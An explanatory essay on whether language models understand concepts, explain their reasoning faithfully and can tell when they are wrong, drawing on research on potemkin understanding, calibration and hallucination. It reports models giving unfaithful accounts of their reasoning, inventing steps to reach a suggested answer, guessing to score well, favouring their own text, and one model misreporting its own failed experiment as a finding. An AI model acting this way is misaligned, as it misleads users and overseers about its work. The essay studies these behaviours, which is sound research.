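A school exam contains a tiny fraction of the questions a teacher could ask, yet teachers trust the results. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. A haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will give a wrong definition, write faulty haiku and reject correct ones, so a single good question can expose the mistake.

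To make this precise, the researchers treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant text x as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and H is the set of interpretations that people might hold. They call a set of questions S a "keystone" if it is the smallest set that nobody with a mistaken interpretation could get entirely right:

if f is in H and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

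A short exam can show that a person understands a concept only because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways. A language model may interpret the concept in a way no person would, and that interpretation could give the right answer to every exam question and still be wrong elsewhere. Exams made for people are therefore valid for language models only if the models misunderstand things in the same ways people do. Mancoridis and colleagues call passing the exam without the understanding "potemkin understanding", after the villages said to have been only facades. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when it had to use the scheme, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme.

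### Defining a concept and using it

The researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory such as the Nash equilibrium, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven language models to define each one, and 94% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to say whether something was an example of the concept, write an example that met extra conditions, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

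They also had language models check their own work in two tests. In the first, nine models each wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept, then judged in a separate query whether each item was a real example. In the second, a model that had correctly answered a question from a standard benchmark wrote five more questions about the same concept, answered them and graded its answers. It also graded versions of those answers in which it had tried to plant a subtle error.

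| Test | Published rate | Answers wrong or inconsistent | Range across language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | 28% | 24% to 33% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% | 23% to 62% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% | 29% to 52% |
| Judge its own examples | 0.22 | 11% | 2% to 32% |
| Grade its own answers | 0.62 | 31% | 18% to 43% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for the three tests with two possible answers, so that a rate of 1 means doing no better than guessing. Their published rate of 0.55 for classification therefore means that about 28% of the answers were wrong. The rates for writing and editing are ordinary error rates.

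In the test where language models judge their own examples, GPT-4o's judgments contradicted what it had set out to write 32% of the time. This suggests that the failure isn't just a wrong but consistent idea of a concept such as slant rhyme, because a model with such an idea would write bad examples and then accept them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as badly, and on game theory it was no more consistent than chance. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, contradicted itself less than 2% of the time, but it did no better than average when it graded its own answers to new questions.

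### What the rates leave out

Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but cannot find one, so some gap between defining a concept and using it is normal. The researchers print mistakes that they think no informed person would make, but they picked these examples to make that point.

The researchers considered the objection that one definition is too short a test. When they also required a language model to classify some examples correctly before it passed, its results on further questions improved only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the language model then got ten more questions right. A student who gets each question right 90% of the time would get ten in a row right only about 35% of the time.

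Some tasks also tested more than the concept. To write an example in game theory, a language model might have to construct a payoff table in which a player's equilibrium strategy uses a certain action with a given probability. Gemini 2.0 failed all of these writing tasks, but they partly test arithmetic. About 80% of the editing answers also came from game theory. For psychological biases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in writing or editing, but 31% of its classifications of posts from a Reddit forum were marked wrong because they differed from what most of three psychologists had chosen.

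The self-grading result has a similar problem. Mancoridis and colleagues call it a lower bound because a language model may also accept its own wrong answers. But they instructed the model to accept only answers that were correct in every detail, including the reasoning, so it could reject an answer over a mistake unrelated to the concept.

These objections mostly concern the size of the gap. In the literary tasks, which needed little calculation, the language models still misclassified 20% to 33% of examples of techniques they had just defined correctly. A correct definition was therefore weak evidence that they could use the concept. It is unknown whether a correct definition from a student would have been stronger evidence.

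### Newer versions of the gap

The seven language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the test on the leading systems of 2026. The closest recent studies find similar gaps in other tasks.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) looks at how language models reason about what other people know. A model might recognise that a shopper doesn't know the milk has gone sour, but still predict that the shopper will put it back. In the most extreme case, a Llama model identified a character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but applied that knowledge correctly only 27.5% of the time. The gap varied widely between models and tasks, and part of it could be closed. The methods the researchers compared included asking for step-by-step reasoning and putting worked examples in the prompt, neither of which changes the model's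 weights. Where such methods work, the model must already have had much of what it needed.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 with their reasoning switched off. Given a rule about strings of text, both models judged well whether a particular string fitted it, with F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.96. Their scores were lower when they had to write down what the rule allows, by 0.26 for GPT-5.1 and 0.08 for Claude. With rules about numbers, Claude had the larger gap. For computer code, what they wrote down as acceptable covered only 36% to 44% of the correct programs. People also find it easier to recognise valid cases than to list them all, so this gap is less strange than failing to use a definition. But a student who asks for all the acceptable answers to an exercise may get an incomplete list with no sign that anything is missing.

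According to *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), language models have good knowledge of software engineering terms and can detect when a term is used in the wrong context, but they are much less reliable at judging definitions. They overlook omissions in incomplete definitions and reject some correct definitions for invented reasons.

One likely cause is that training can store knowledge in a form that suits some questions and not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the "reversal curse", in which a language model can name a celebrity's parent but can't name the celebrity when given the parent. It reverses the facts easily if both are in the prompt, so it can handle the relation but stored the fact in only one direction. The same survey reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the solution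 was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the rule was the same. Reasoning models do much better, but the likelihood of the answer still affects them. The survey concludes that language models do understand things in use, but unevenly, depending on the statistics of their training data.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

So far, language models have explained tasks better than they have performed them. With simple arithmetic, a model can get the right answer and correctly explain how to do the calculation, yet use a different method from the one it explains.

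Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any working. The model uses two paths at once. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. This resembles the overlapping rules that Llama 3 uses for subtraction.

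The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. That is the method children learn at school, but when the researchers traced how Claude had computed the answer in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before.

Anthropic's explanation is that Claude learned to explain arithmetic separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain by imitating explanations people had written, but no text describes how to add inside a neural network, so training had to find a method. The method is also more widely useful than Claude's account suggests. The researchers found the part that handles 6 and 9 active in a list of academic references, where it helped predict that volume 36 of a certain journal came out in 1995. When they replaced it with the part that handles 9 and 9, the predicted year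 changed to 1998.

Like the tracing in the Dallas example, this tracing relies on the kind of substitute network that *Circuit Tracing* describes, and Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts. Claude could conceivably do something like carrying in the part the method misses, though the change from 1995 to 1998 is good evidence that the last-digit path affects the answer.

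### True explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is true if it describes the subject correctly, and faithful if it describes how the language model reached its answer. Claude's account of the sum was true but not faithful, because it described a correct way to add that wasn't the one Claude had used. The table shows how an explanation can have one of these properties without the other. The pulley example is invented, and the others come from Anthropic's tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

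| What the language model does | What it writes | True of the subject? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the square root of 0.64 by way of the square root of 64 | The same steps | Yes | Yes |
| Adds 36 and 59 by an estimate and a last digit | "Carry the 1" | Yes | No |
| Halves the force for every movable pulley on a single rope | The same rule | No | Yes |
| Guesses the cosine of a large number | That it did a calculation | Usually not | No |

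For most teaching, it matters more that an explanation is true than that it describes how the explainer got the answer. A child can learn to carry the one, but nobody could teach Claude's own method, which relies on a large stock of stored patterns. The written steps also prove the answer, since anyone who follows them will get 95, however Claude arrived at it. Similarly, an adult who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 may explain it to a child by adding up seven eights.

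Faithfulness matters when someone wants to know what else the language model will get right. A person who carries the one correctly can add two 30-digit numbers on paper. Someone who took Claude's account literally would expect it to do the same without writing out the steps, but a method based on estimates and last digits might not work on numbers that long. Faithfulness also matters when the reader can't check the steps. If a language model recommends one medical test over another and gives its reasons, a patient may have only those reasons to judge the recommendation by.

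### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Researchers can measure an explanation's faithfulness without looking inside the language model. If an explanation gives the model's real reason for an answer, it should help someone predict the model's answer to a related question. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it was not. The researchers generated related questions, kept those whose answer a reader could infer from the explanation, and calculated

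precision = (questions where the reader's prediction matched the actual answer) / (questions where the reader could make a prediction)

On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, where guessing would give 50%. Explanations written before the answer were no better overall than those written afterwards. The explanations that people found most plausible were no more useful for prediction, so readers can't identify the most faithful explanation by choosing the most convincing one. The correlation between plausibility and usefulness for prediction was about 0.02, compared with about 0.38 between different people's plausibility ratings.

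Those language models are now old, and the study did not measure how well readers would have predicted the answers without an explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added that comparison and tested 18 newer language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each one made yes-or-no judgments about people described in a few lines, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. Other language models then predicted its judgment of a similar person who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

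gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the explanations have removed a third of the errors. Every language model's explanations helped on average, removing 11% to 37% of the errors. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a language model that gives different answers to the same question can't be perfectly predictable. Qwen3-32B's explanations removed 36% of the errors, but even a perfect predictor could have removed only 78%.

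Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, a self-driving car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. Explanations from the larger commercial models misled the predictors about half as often as those from the smallest open models, but there was no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

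These judgments have two possible answers, so they are easy to score but unlike most of what learners ask. An explanation of photosynthesis can take countless forms, and no reader could predict which one will come next from an account of the model's reasoning. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking only whether an explanation narrows down the possible outputs. The predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study were also language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used human participants as well, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive.

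A language model's explanation can fail the test even when its answers are right. Limpijankit and colleagues imagine a model that says dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim", then correctly says that starfish don't. The explanation fails because it implies that starfish swim, and a student who believed it would wrongly expect them to.

### Mistakes in real conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took the questions in *Would this change your answer?* from real conversations with chatbots. They had one language model look for unexpected behaviour in another, then try different edits to the prompt to find the cause.

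In one case, researchers asked Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, to explain a function, as a programmer might well do. The function, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds its second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma explained that it gives a number from 2 to 9, and got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the code otherwise unchanged, it got the range wrong once in 30. Gemma could evidently work out what the code does, but names that suggested a range led it to explain what such a function usually does.

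Mayne and colleagues tested explanations of routine judgments, where the reasons are often the obvious ones. Their results may not apply to strange mistakes like Gemma's, which learners most need to be warned about.

Karvonen and colleagues had one language model predict which edits to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. They gave it three tools that describe the other model's activations in words, but none improved its predictions. The tools usually picked up both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that the feature had caused the behaviour.

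### What written reasoning leaves out

The working that a reasoning model writes out affects its answer, but it can still be an unfaithful explanation because it may leave out other things that affected the answer.

Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that the answer is probably C. If the language model changes its answer to C, they check whether the hint appears in its working. Anthropic traced a case of this kind, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a hard problem and a suggested answer, then worked backwards from the suggestion and invented steps that led to it. A student who writes "I got 4, is that right?" gives the model the same kind of hint.

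Hint tests have become less informative. Mayne and colleagues point out that newer language models are misled by planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine but doesn't show that the models' written working is faithful. Good results on hint tests also may not carry over to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study by Hase and Potts in which a method for making explanations more faithful improved results by 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Mayne and colleagues' own measure doesn't use hints, and the written working helped predictors on that measure too when it replaced the explanation meant for users.

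*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also shows directly that some of the computation never appears in the text. In its experiment, language models produced meaningless filler before answering arithmetic problems, which gave them more tokens over which to compute. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on one set of problems rose from 51% to 62%. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right without filler and all of them with it. The effect varied between language models, and for some, including GPT-5.5, limits on how outsiders can use the system may have skewed the figures. When a language model does benefit from filler, its written steps may accurately record some of its computation and leave out the rest.

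### Whether a language model can observe itself

A language model might give unfaithful explanations because it has no access to its own workings and has to guess, as an outsider would. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation removed more prediction errors than the outsider's, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the family. This held even when the outsider was a stronger model. But the advantage was small even in the GPT-5 family, where it was largest. There, an outsider's explanation removed 32% of the errors and the model's own removed 36%. So most of what makes these explanations useful is available to anyone who can see the question and the answer.

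Jack Lindsey, who led the tracing of Claude, tried a more direct test in 2025. He injected "thoughts" into language models by altering their activations, and found that the models could at least sometimes detect and describe them (Quanta Magazine, *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts*, 2026). A correct description is hard to explain as imitation of human explanations, because the clue is in the activations and not in the text. But occasionally noticing an injected pattern is much simpler than reporting how one adds two numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the one shows that a language model can add correctly and still misreport how it did so.

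Language models can also gain self-knowledge through training. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on thousands of records of how edits to a prompt had changed the models' own behaviour. The models then predicted the effects of new edits much better, including edits to kinds of prompt that had not been in the training. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker, mixed results. The researchers do not call any of this introspection, since a model could learn regularities in its own behaviour the same way it learns them about anything else.

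## Whether a language model can tell when it is likely to be wrong

A language model that cannot report how it reached an answer might still be able to judge whether the answer is right, as people often can. Someone who does not know how they recognise a friend's voice on the phone can still tell how sure they are that it is the friend. For a learner, a warning on doubtful answers would be more useful than an account of the method, because it would show which answers to check first.

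### Calibration and discrimination

When a language model gives a confidence level with every answer, calibration is how closely those levels match the share of answers that are right. If the model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute

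ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Here N is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence, and acc(Bₘ) is the share that are right. For example, a language model might give 50 of 100 answers with 90% confidence and get 40 right (80%), and give the other 50 with 60% confidence and get 30 right (60%). Its error would be 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

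Steyvers and colleagues measure discrimination with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties usually count as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The 70 right and 30 wrong answers in the example make 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 800 pairs and the same confidence in 1,000, so the AUC is (800 + 500)/2,100, or about 0.62.

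The two measures can come apart completely. The table compares three imaginary systems that each get 70 of 100 answers right.

| System | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 90% for 40, 60% for 30 | 90% for 10, 60% for 20 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Same confidence every time | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always nearly certain | 99% | 98% | 0.29 | 1 |

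The second system is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors, because its confidence scores don't show a learner which answers to check. The third is badly overconfident, but anyone who noticed that a score of 98% means the answer is wrong could catch every mistake.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

For a multiple-choice question, the network computes a probability for each of the tokens A, B, C and D. Steyvers and colleagues took these four probabilities and rescaled them to add up to one. If the four letters had probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens, the confidence in A would be 0.40/0.80, or 50%.

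The probability a language model gives to its answer measures its confidence less well when the answer is free text, because the probability is split among different ways of wording the same answer. A language model that is certain a bridge opened in 1890 might give "In 1890" a probability of 0.4 and "It opened in 1890" a probability of 0.3. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by having the language model read the question and its own answer, then judge whether the answer was true. They called the probability it gave to "true" P(True). They also trained a classifier on top of the network to estimate the chance that the language model will get a question right, which they called P(IK), for "I know". If 12 of 20 attempts at a question are right, P(IK) should be 0.6.

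Chatbot users rarely see the probabilities a language model computes for its tokens, but they can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates a figure such as "80%" as text, like the rest of its answer, so the figure is not guaranteed to match those probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that stated percentages are less accurate than confidence read from the token probabilities, though prompting the model to check each step can make the stated percentages more accurate.

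A third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed a version called semantic entropy. They first have the language model answer a question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Another language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. "In 1890" and "It opened in 1890" therefore count as one answer. Finally, they compute

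entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is each group's share of the total. The simplest version just counts answers. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they fall into groups of five, three and two, it is about 1.03, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.30. For a long explanation, the researchers break the text into separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and ask those repeatedly.

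This method is good at catching arbitrary guesses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. Because the three answers all differed, their entropy was as high as possible, and anyone who repeated the question would have had reason to doubt them.

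Other errors are more consistent. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, when the right answer is 1. Answers that fall into two groups have an entropy of at most 0.69, well below the maximum of 2.30 for ten attempts. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for arbitrary errors and did not expect it to catch mistakes that a language model makes repeatedly.

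### What post-training does to confidence

Early language models were poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave their answers did not match how often those answers were right. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) found this in T5, BART and GPT-2. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The models could also predict to some extent which questions they would get right, but these predictions were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question.

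GPT-4's calibration error on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards, according to OpenAI's 2023 technical report.

The first figure follows from how language models learn to predict text. Suppose a certain answer follows a question 70% of the time in the training text, and the network gives it a probability of q. With the usual measure of error, the average penalty is

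−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

which is 0.61 when q is 0.7, 0.76 when it is 0.9 and 1.39 when it is 0.99. Overconfidence is expensive, and the penalty is lowest when q equals the true frequency. Kalai and colleagues make this argument more generally. If raising or lowering a whole group of probabilities by the same factor would reduce the error, training should find that improvement, so the network should end up at a point where no such change helps.

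Post-training often gives a language model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. If the model estimates that answer A is 70% likely to be right and B 30%, it will score highest on average by always choosing A. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of giving answer A towards 1, and that probability stops being an estimate of how likely A is to be right.

A language model's confidence may help separate right answers from wrong ones even when it is too high or too low overall. Steyvers and colleagues tested language models that had all been through post-training. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 were overconfident on multiple-choice questions, but their AUC was still about 0.75. A small version of GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident on trivia questions, with an AUC of 0.78. People who read the models' explanations were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.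 The exact scores depend on the choice of questions, because the researchers chose similar numbers of questions at different levels of confidence.

A system can reach an AUC of that size without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones within a subject. Suppose it gets 45 of 50 questions about capital cities right and 20 of 50 about birthdays, and always states 90% confidence for capitals and 40% for birthdays. It is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.77, but its confidence reflects only that birthdays are harder than capitals, not which birthdays it got wrong. Nothing shows that GPT-3.5 got its score this way, but a learner who asks ten questions about pulleys needs to know which answers are wrong, and an average over many subjects doesn't measure whether the model's confidence would reveal that.

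### Names a language model recognises

Researchers have found a signal inside language models that seems to separate what they know from what they don't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two small versions of Google's Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the language model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then split the activations into features, much as Lindsey and colleagues had features for Texas and California in Claude, and gave each feature a score:

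separation = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

The researchers wanted features that worked across all four kinds of name, so they chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four, once for known names and once for unknown names. The known-name feature responded to Michael Jordan, the film *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". As a check, they tried 283 songs released after the training data ended. The unknown-name feature was active more often on these songs, and the known-name feature less often.

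Altering the features changed the model's behaviour. When asked 100 questions about unknown names, the chatbot version of the smaller Gemma normally declined to answer some of them, but it declined nearly all when the researchers boosted the feature for unknown names. Boosting that feature also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing it from the network's weights made the model decline much less often. Boosting the feature for known names had a smaller effect overall, but in one example it led Gemma to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

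Normally, attention units in the later layers carry facts from the name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues found that these units attend less to the name when the feature for unknown names is active. They had found both features in Gemma before post-training, which suggests that post-training taught the chatbot to decline by using a signal it already had. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1, and the boosts were large compared with ordinary activations.

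Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Features that lead Claude to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. Claude therefore names the sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer the same question about "Michael Batkin", a name the researchers made up.

This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but knows little about the person. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous image-recognition paper by other people. They suggest that Claude recognised his name, which switched off the default reply, but couldn't recall any of his papers, so it produced a plausible title. Ferrando and colleagues could not have seen this in Gemma because they had discarded every name that fell between known and unknown.

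This signal responds to the name in a question, and a model can recognise a name without having the answer. This seriously limits the signal's use to anyone learning about a common subject. A question about an unusual hoist would contain familiar words such as "pulley", "rope" and "load", so nothing in it would trigger the feature for unknown names. Ferrando and colleagues found other features that predicted wrong answers, which may reflect a more general kind of uncertainty, but they caution that recognising names does not imply other kinds of self-knowledge.

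### Facts that have no pattern

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting court cases a language model had invented. The paper proves that a language model that predicts text well can be expected to produce some false statements, even if it was trained on perfectly accurate text.

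Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof by comparing writing with marking. Imagine a test made up half of true statements from the training text and half of random false ones. A language model can take this test if we count it as accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Their result is

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when marking) − |V|/|E| − δ

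For each person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so plausible errors far outnumber valid statements. One kind of miscalibration should also be small before post-training. Under these conditions, a language model that misjudges whether a given birthday is correct 10% of the time will get at least about 20% wrong when it writes birthdays itself.

How often a language model gets birthdays wrong depends on how many of them its training text mentions only once. The reasoning uses an idea of Alan Turing's. If 200 of 1,000 statements about birthdays concern people who appear only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next such statement will concern someone new. That person's birthday isn't in the training text, and the model can't infer it from anything else. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a language model without post-training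 should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

The proof does not show that chatbots must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of answers, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system would never hallucinate, but its output would match the text people write very poorly, so it would not be calibrated in the sense the proof uses. A chatbot could similarly decline to answer whenever it is unsure.

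An internal model could help with pulleys, because a few principles determine the force even in hoists that no text has described, but it wouldn't help with birthdays, because nothing else about a person determines the date. When a language model gets the force in a hoist wrong, the more likely cause is what Kalai and colleagues call a poor model, one that can't represent the pattern or hasn't learned it well. They give letter counting as an example. DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" in four pieces, D, EEP, SEE and K, and has to answer straight away. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

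### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a language model to decline when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rate an admission of ignorance below an answer with invented facts.

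They propose that each question should state how confident a language model has to be before it answers. With a threshold of t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If a language model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the middle one, but its formula gives 3.) With a threshold of 90%, someone who is 80% sure should stay silent, because answering would lose them a point on average. Some human exams have used such penalties, including Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT.

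Alongside the paper, OpenAI published a comparison that shows how much a test can fail to reveal. It gave two of its 2025 reasoning models the same set of hard factual questions. The last two rows of the table show the results under Kalai and colleagues' scoring.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right, among questions it answered | 46% | 24% |
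| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, 1 point off for each error | −4 | −51 |

On a normal leaderboard, o4-mini would rank slightly higher despite making almost three times as many errors. The comparison also suggests that the newer model has some ability to tell when it is likely to be wrong. If it had known about as much as o4-mini and declined questions at random, only about 24% of its answers would have been right, instead of 46%. It still answered too often, because with a one-point penalty for each error it would have scored below 0, which is the score for declining every question. OpenAI had not told either model about a penalty, and they might have done better if it had.

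The argument explains why a developer who cares about test scores might end up with a language model that guesses, but not how much of the guessing comes from tests. Companies also train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, and people may prefer a confident answer. Better grading can't supply information that the model lacks. If a model can't tell its good answers about hoists from its bad ones, a penalty for wrong answers would lead it to withhold both.

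Developers also train many reasoning models by rewarding right answers. When a program checks only the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution, and "I can't solve this" gets none. Kalai and colleagues' penalty would be easy to add to this training, because the program already identifies wrong answers.

### Confident answers from a false model

An internal model of a subject would only partly help a language model detect its own mistakes. It can expose a mistake in a rule, as with the three touching gears, but if the internal model itself is false, every way of reasoning from it leads to the same mistake.

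The students who thought that a ball whirled on a string would keep curving after its release, for example, would give the same answer ten times out of ten, and matching answers about a hammer thrower and a slingshot. They would look well informed by the measures above, because their semantic entropy would be zero and the questions would be familiar to them. Only a comparison with a real ball, or with someone who knows the physics, would expose the mistake.

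A narrow rule can produce answers as consistent as those from an internal model. A language model that halved the force for each pulley on a single rope would give the same wrong answer every time. Agreement among repeated answers therefore shows only that something stable produced them, which could be a true internal model, a false one, a rule of thumb or a remembered sentence. Disagreement is more informative, because it suggests that the language model has no stable basis for its answer to that question.

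Gemma 3 made a mistake when Karvonen and colleagues asked it to explain a function whose inputs had misleading names. Asking again would usually have produced another wrong answer, but renaming the inputs nearly always produced the right one. Changing the question was therefore a much better way to check the answer than repeating it.

Good calibration is weak evidence of an internal model, for a similar reason. A language model could learn from experience that it tends to get long multiplications and obscure people's birthdays wrong, without representing anything about multiplication or those people. Confidence that changed for the right reason would be stronger evidence. Suppose a description of a hoist leaves out where one rope is tied, and the force depends on it. A language model working from an internal model should become less sure of the force but stay sure of everything that doesn't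 depend on that rope. A language model relying on a rule about which topics are hard would become less sure of all its answers or none of them.

### Judging its own work

Explanations, essays and research plans don't have a single right answer, so a language model that checks its own work has to judge quality. It may lack information, and it may also be biased. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, choose between products or academic papers based on descriptions, some written by people and others by language models. The models tended to choose items that a language model had described.

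A larger experiment on hiring, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), found that language models preferred résumés they had written to those written by people or other language models. The bias against human résumés ranged from 68% to 88% across the major models, even after the researchers controlled for quality.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) lists possible explanations for these preferences that don't require the model to have any idea of self. A language model may favour text that seems familiar, as its own text does. Or training may have taught it that a certain style is good, so that it writes in that style and favours it in other text. In either case, the model would be a poor judge of whether its own explanation is better than a textbook's.

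Even the leading language models of 2026 produce work that someone else has to check. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met that standard, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

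In an earlier round of the same tests, GPT-6 Astra made an error that it should have been able to catch. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that it ran a small experiment on other language models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the other models could do. The numbers were correct, but GPT-6 Astra was wrong about what caused them.

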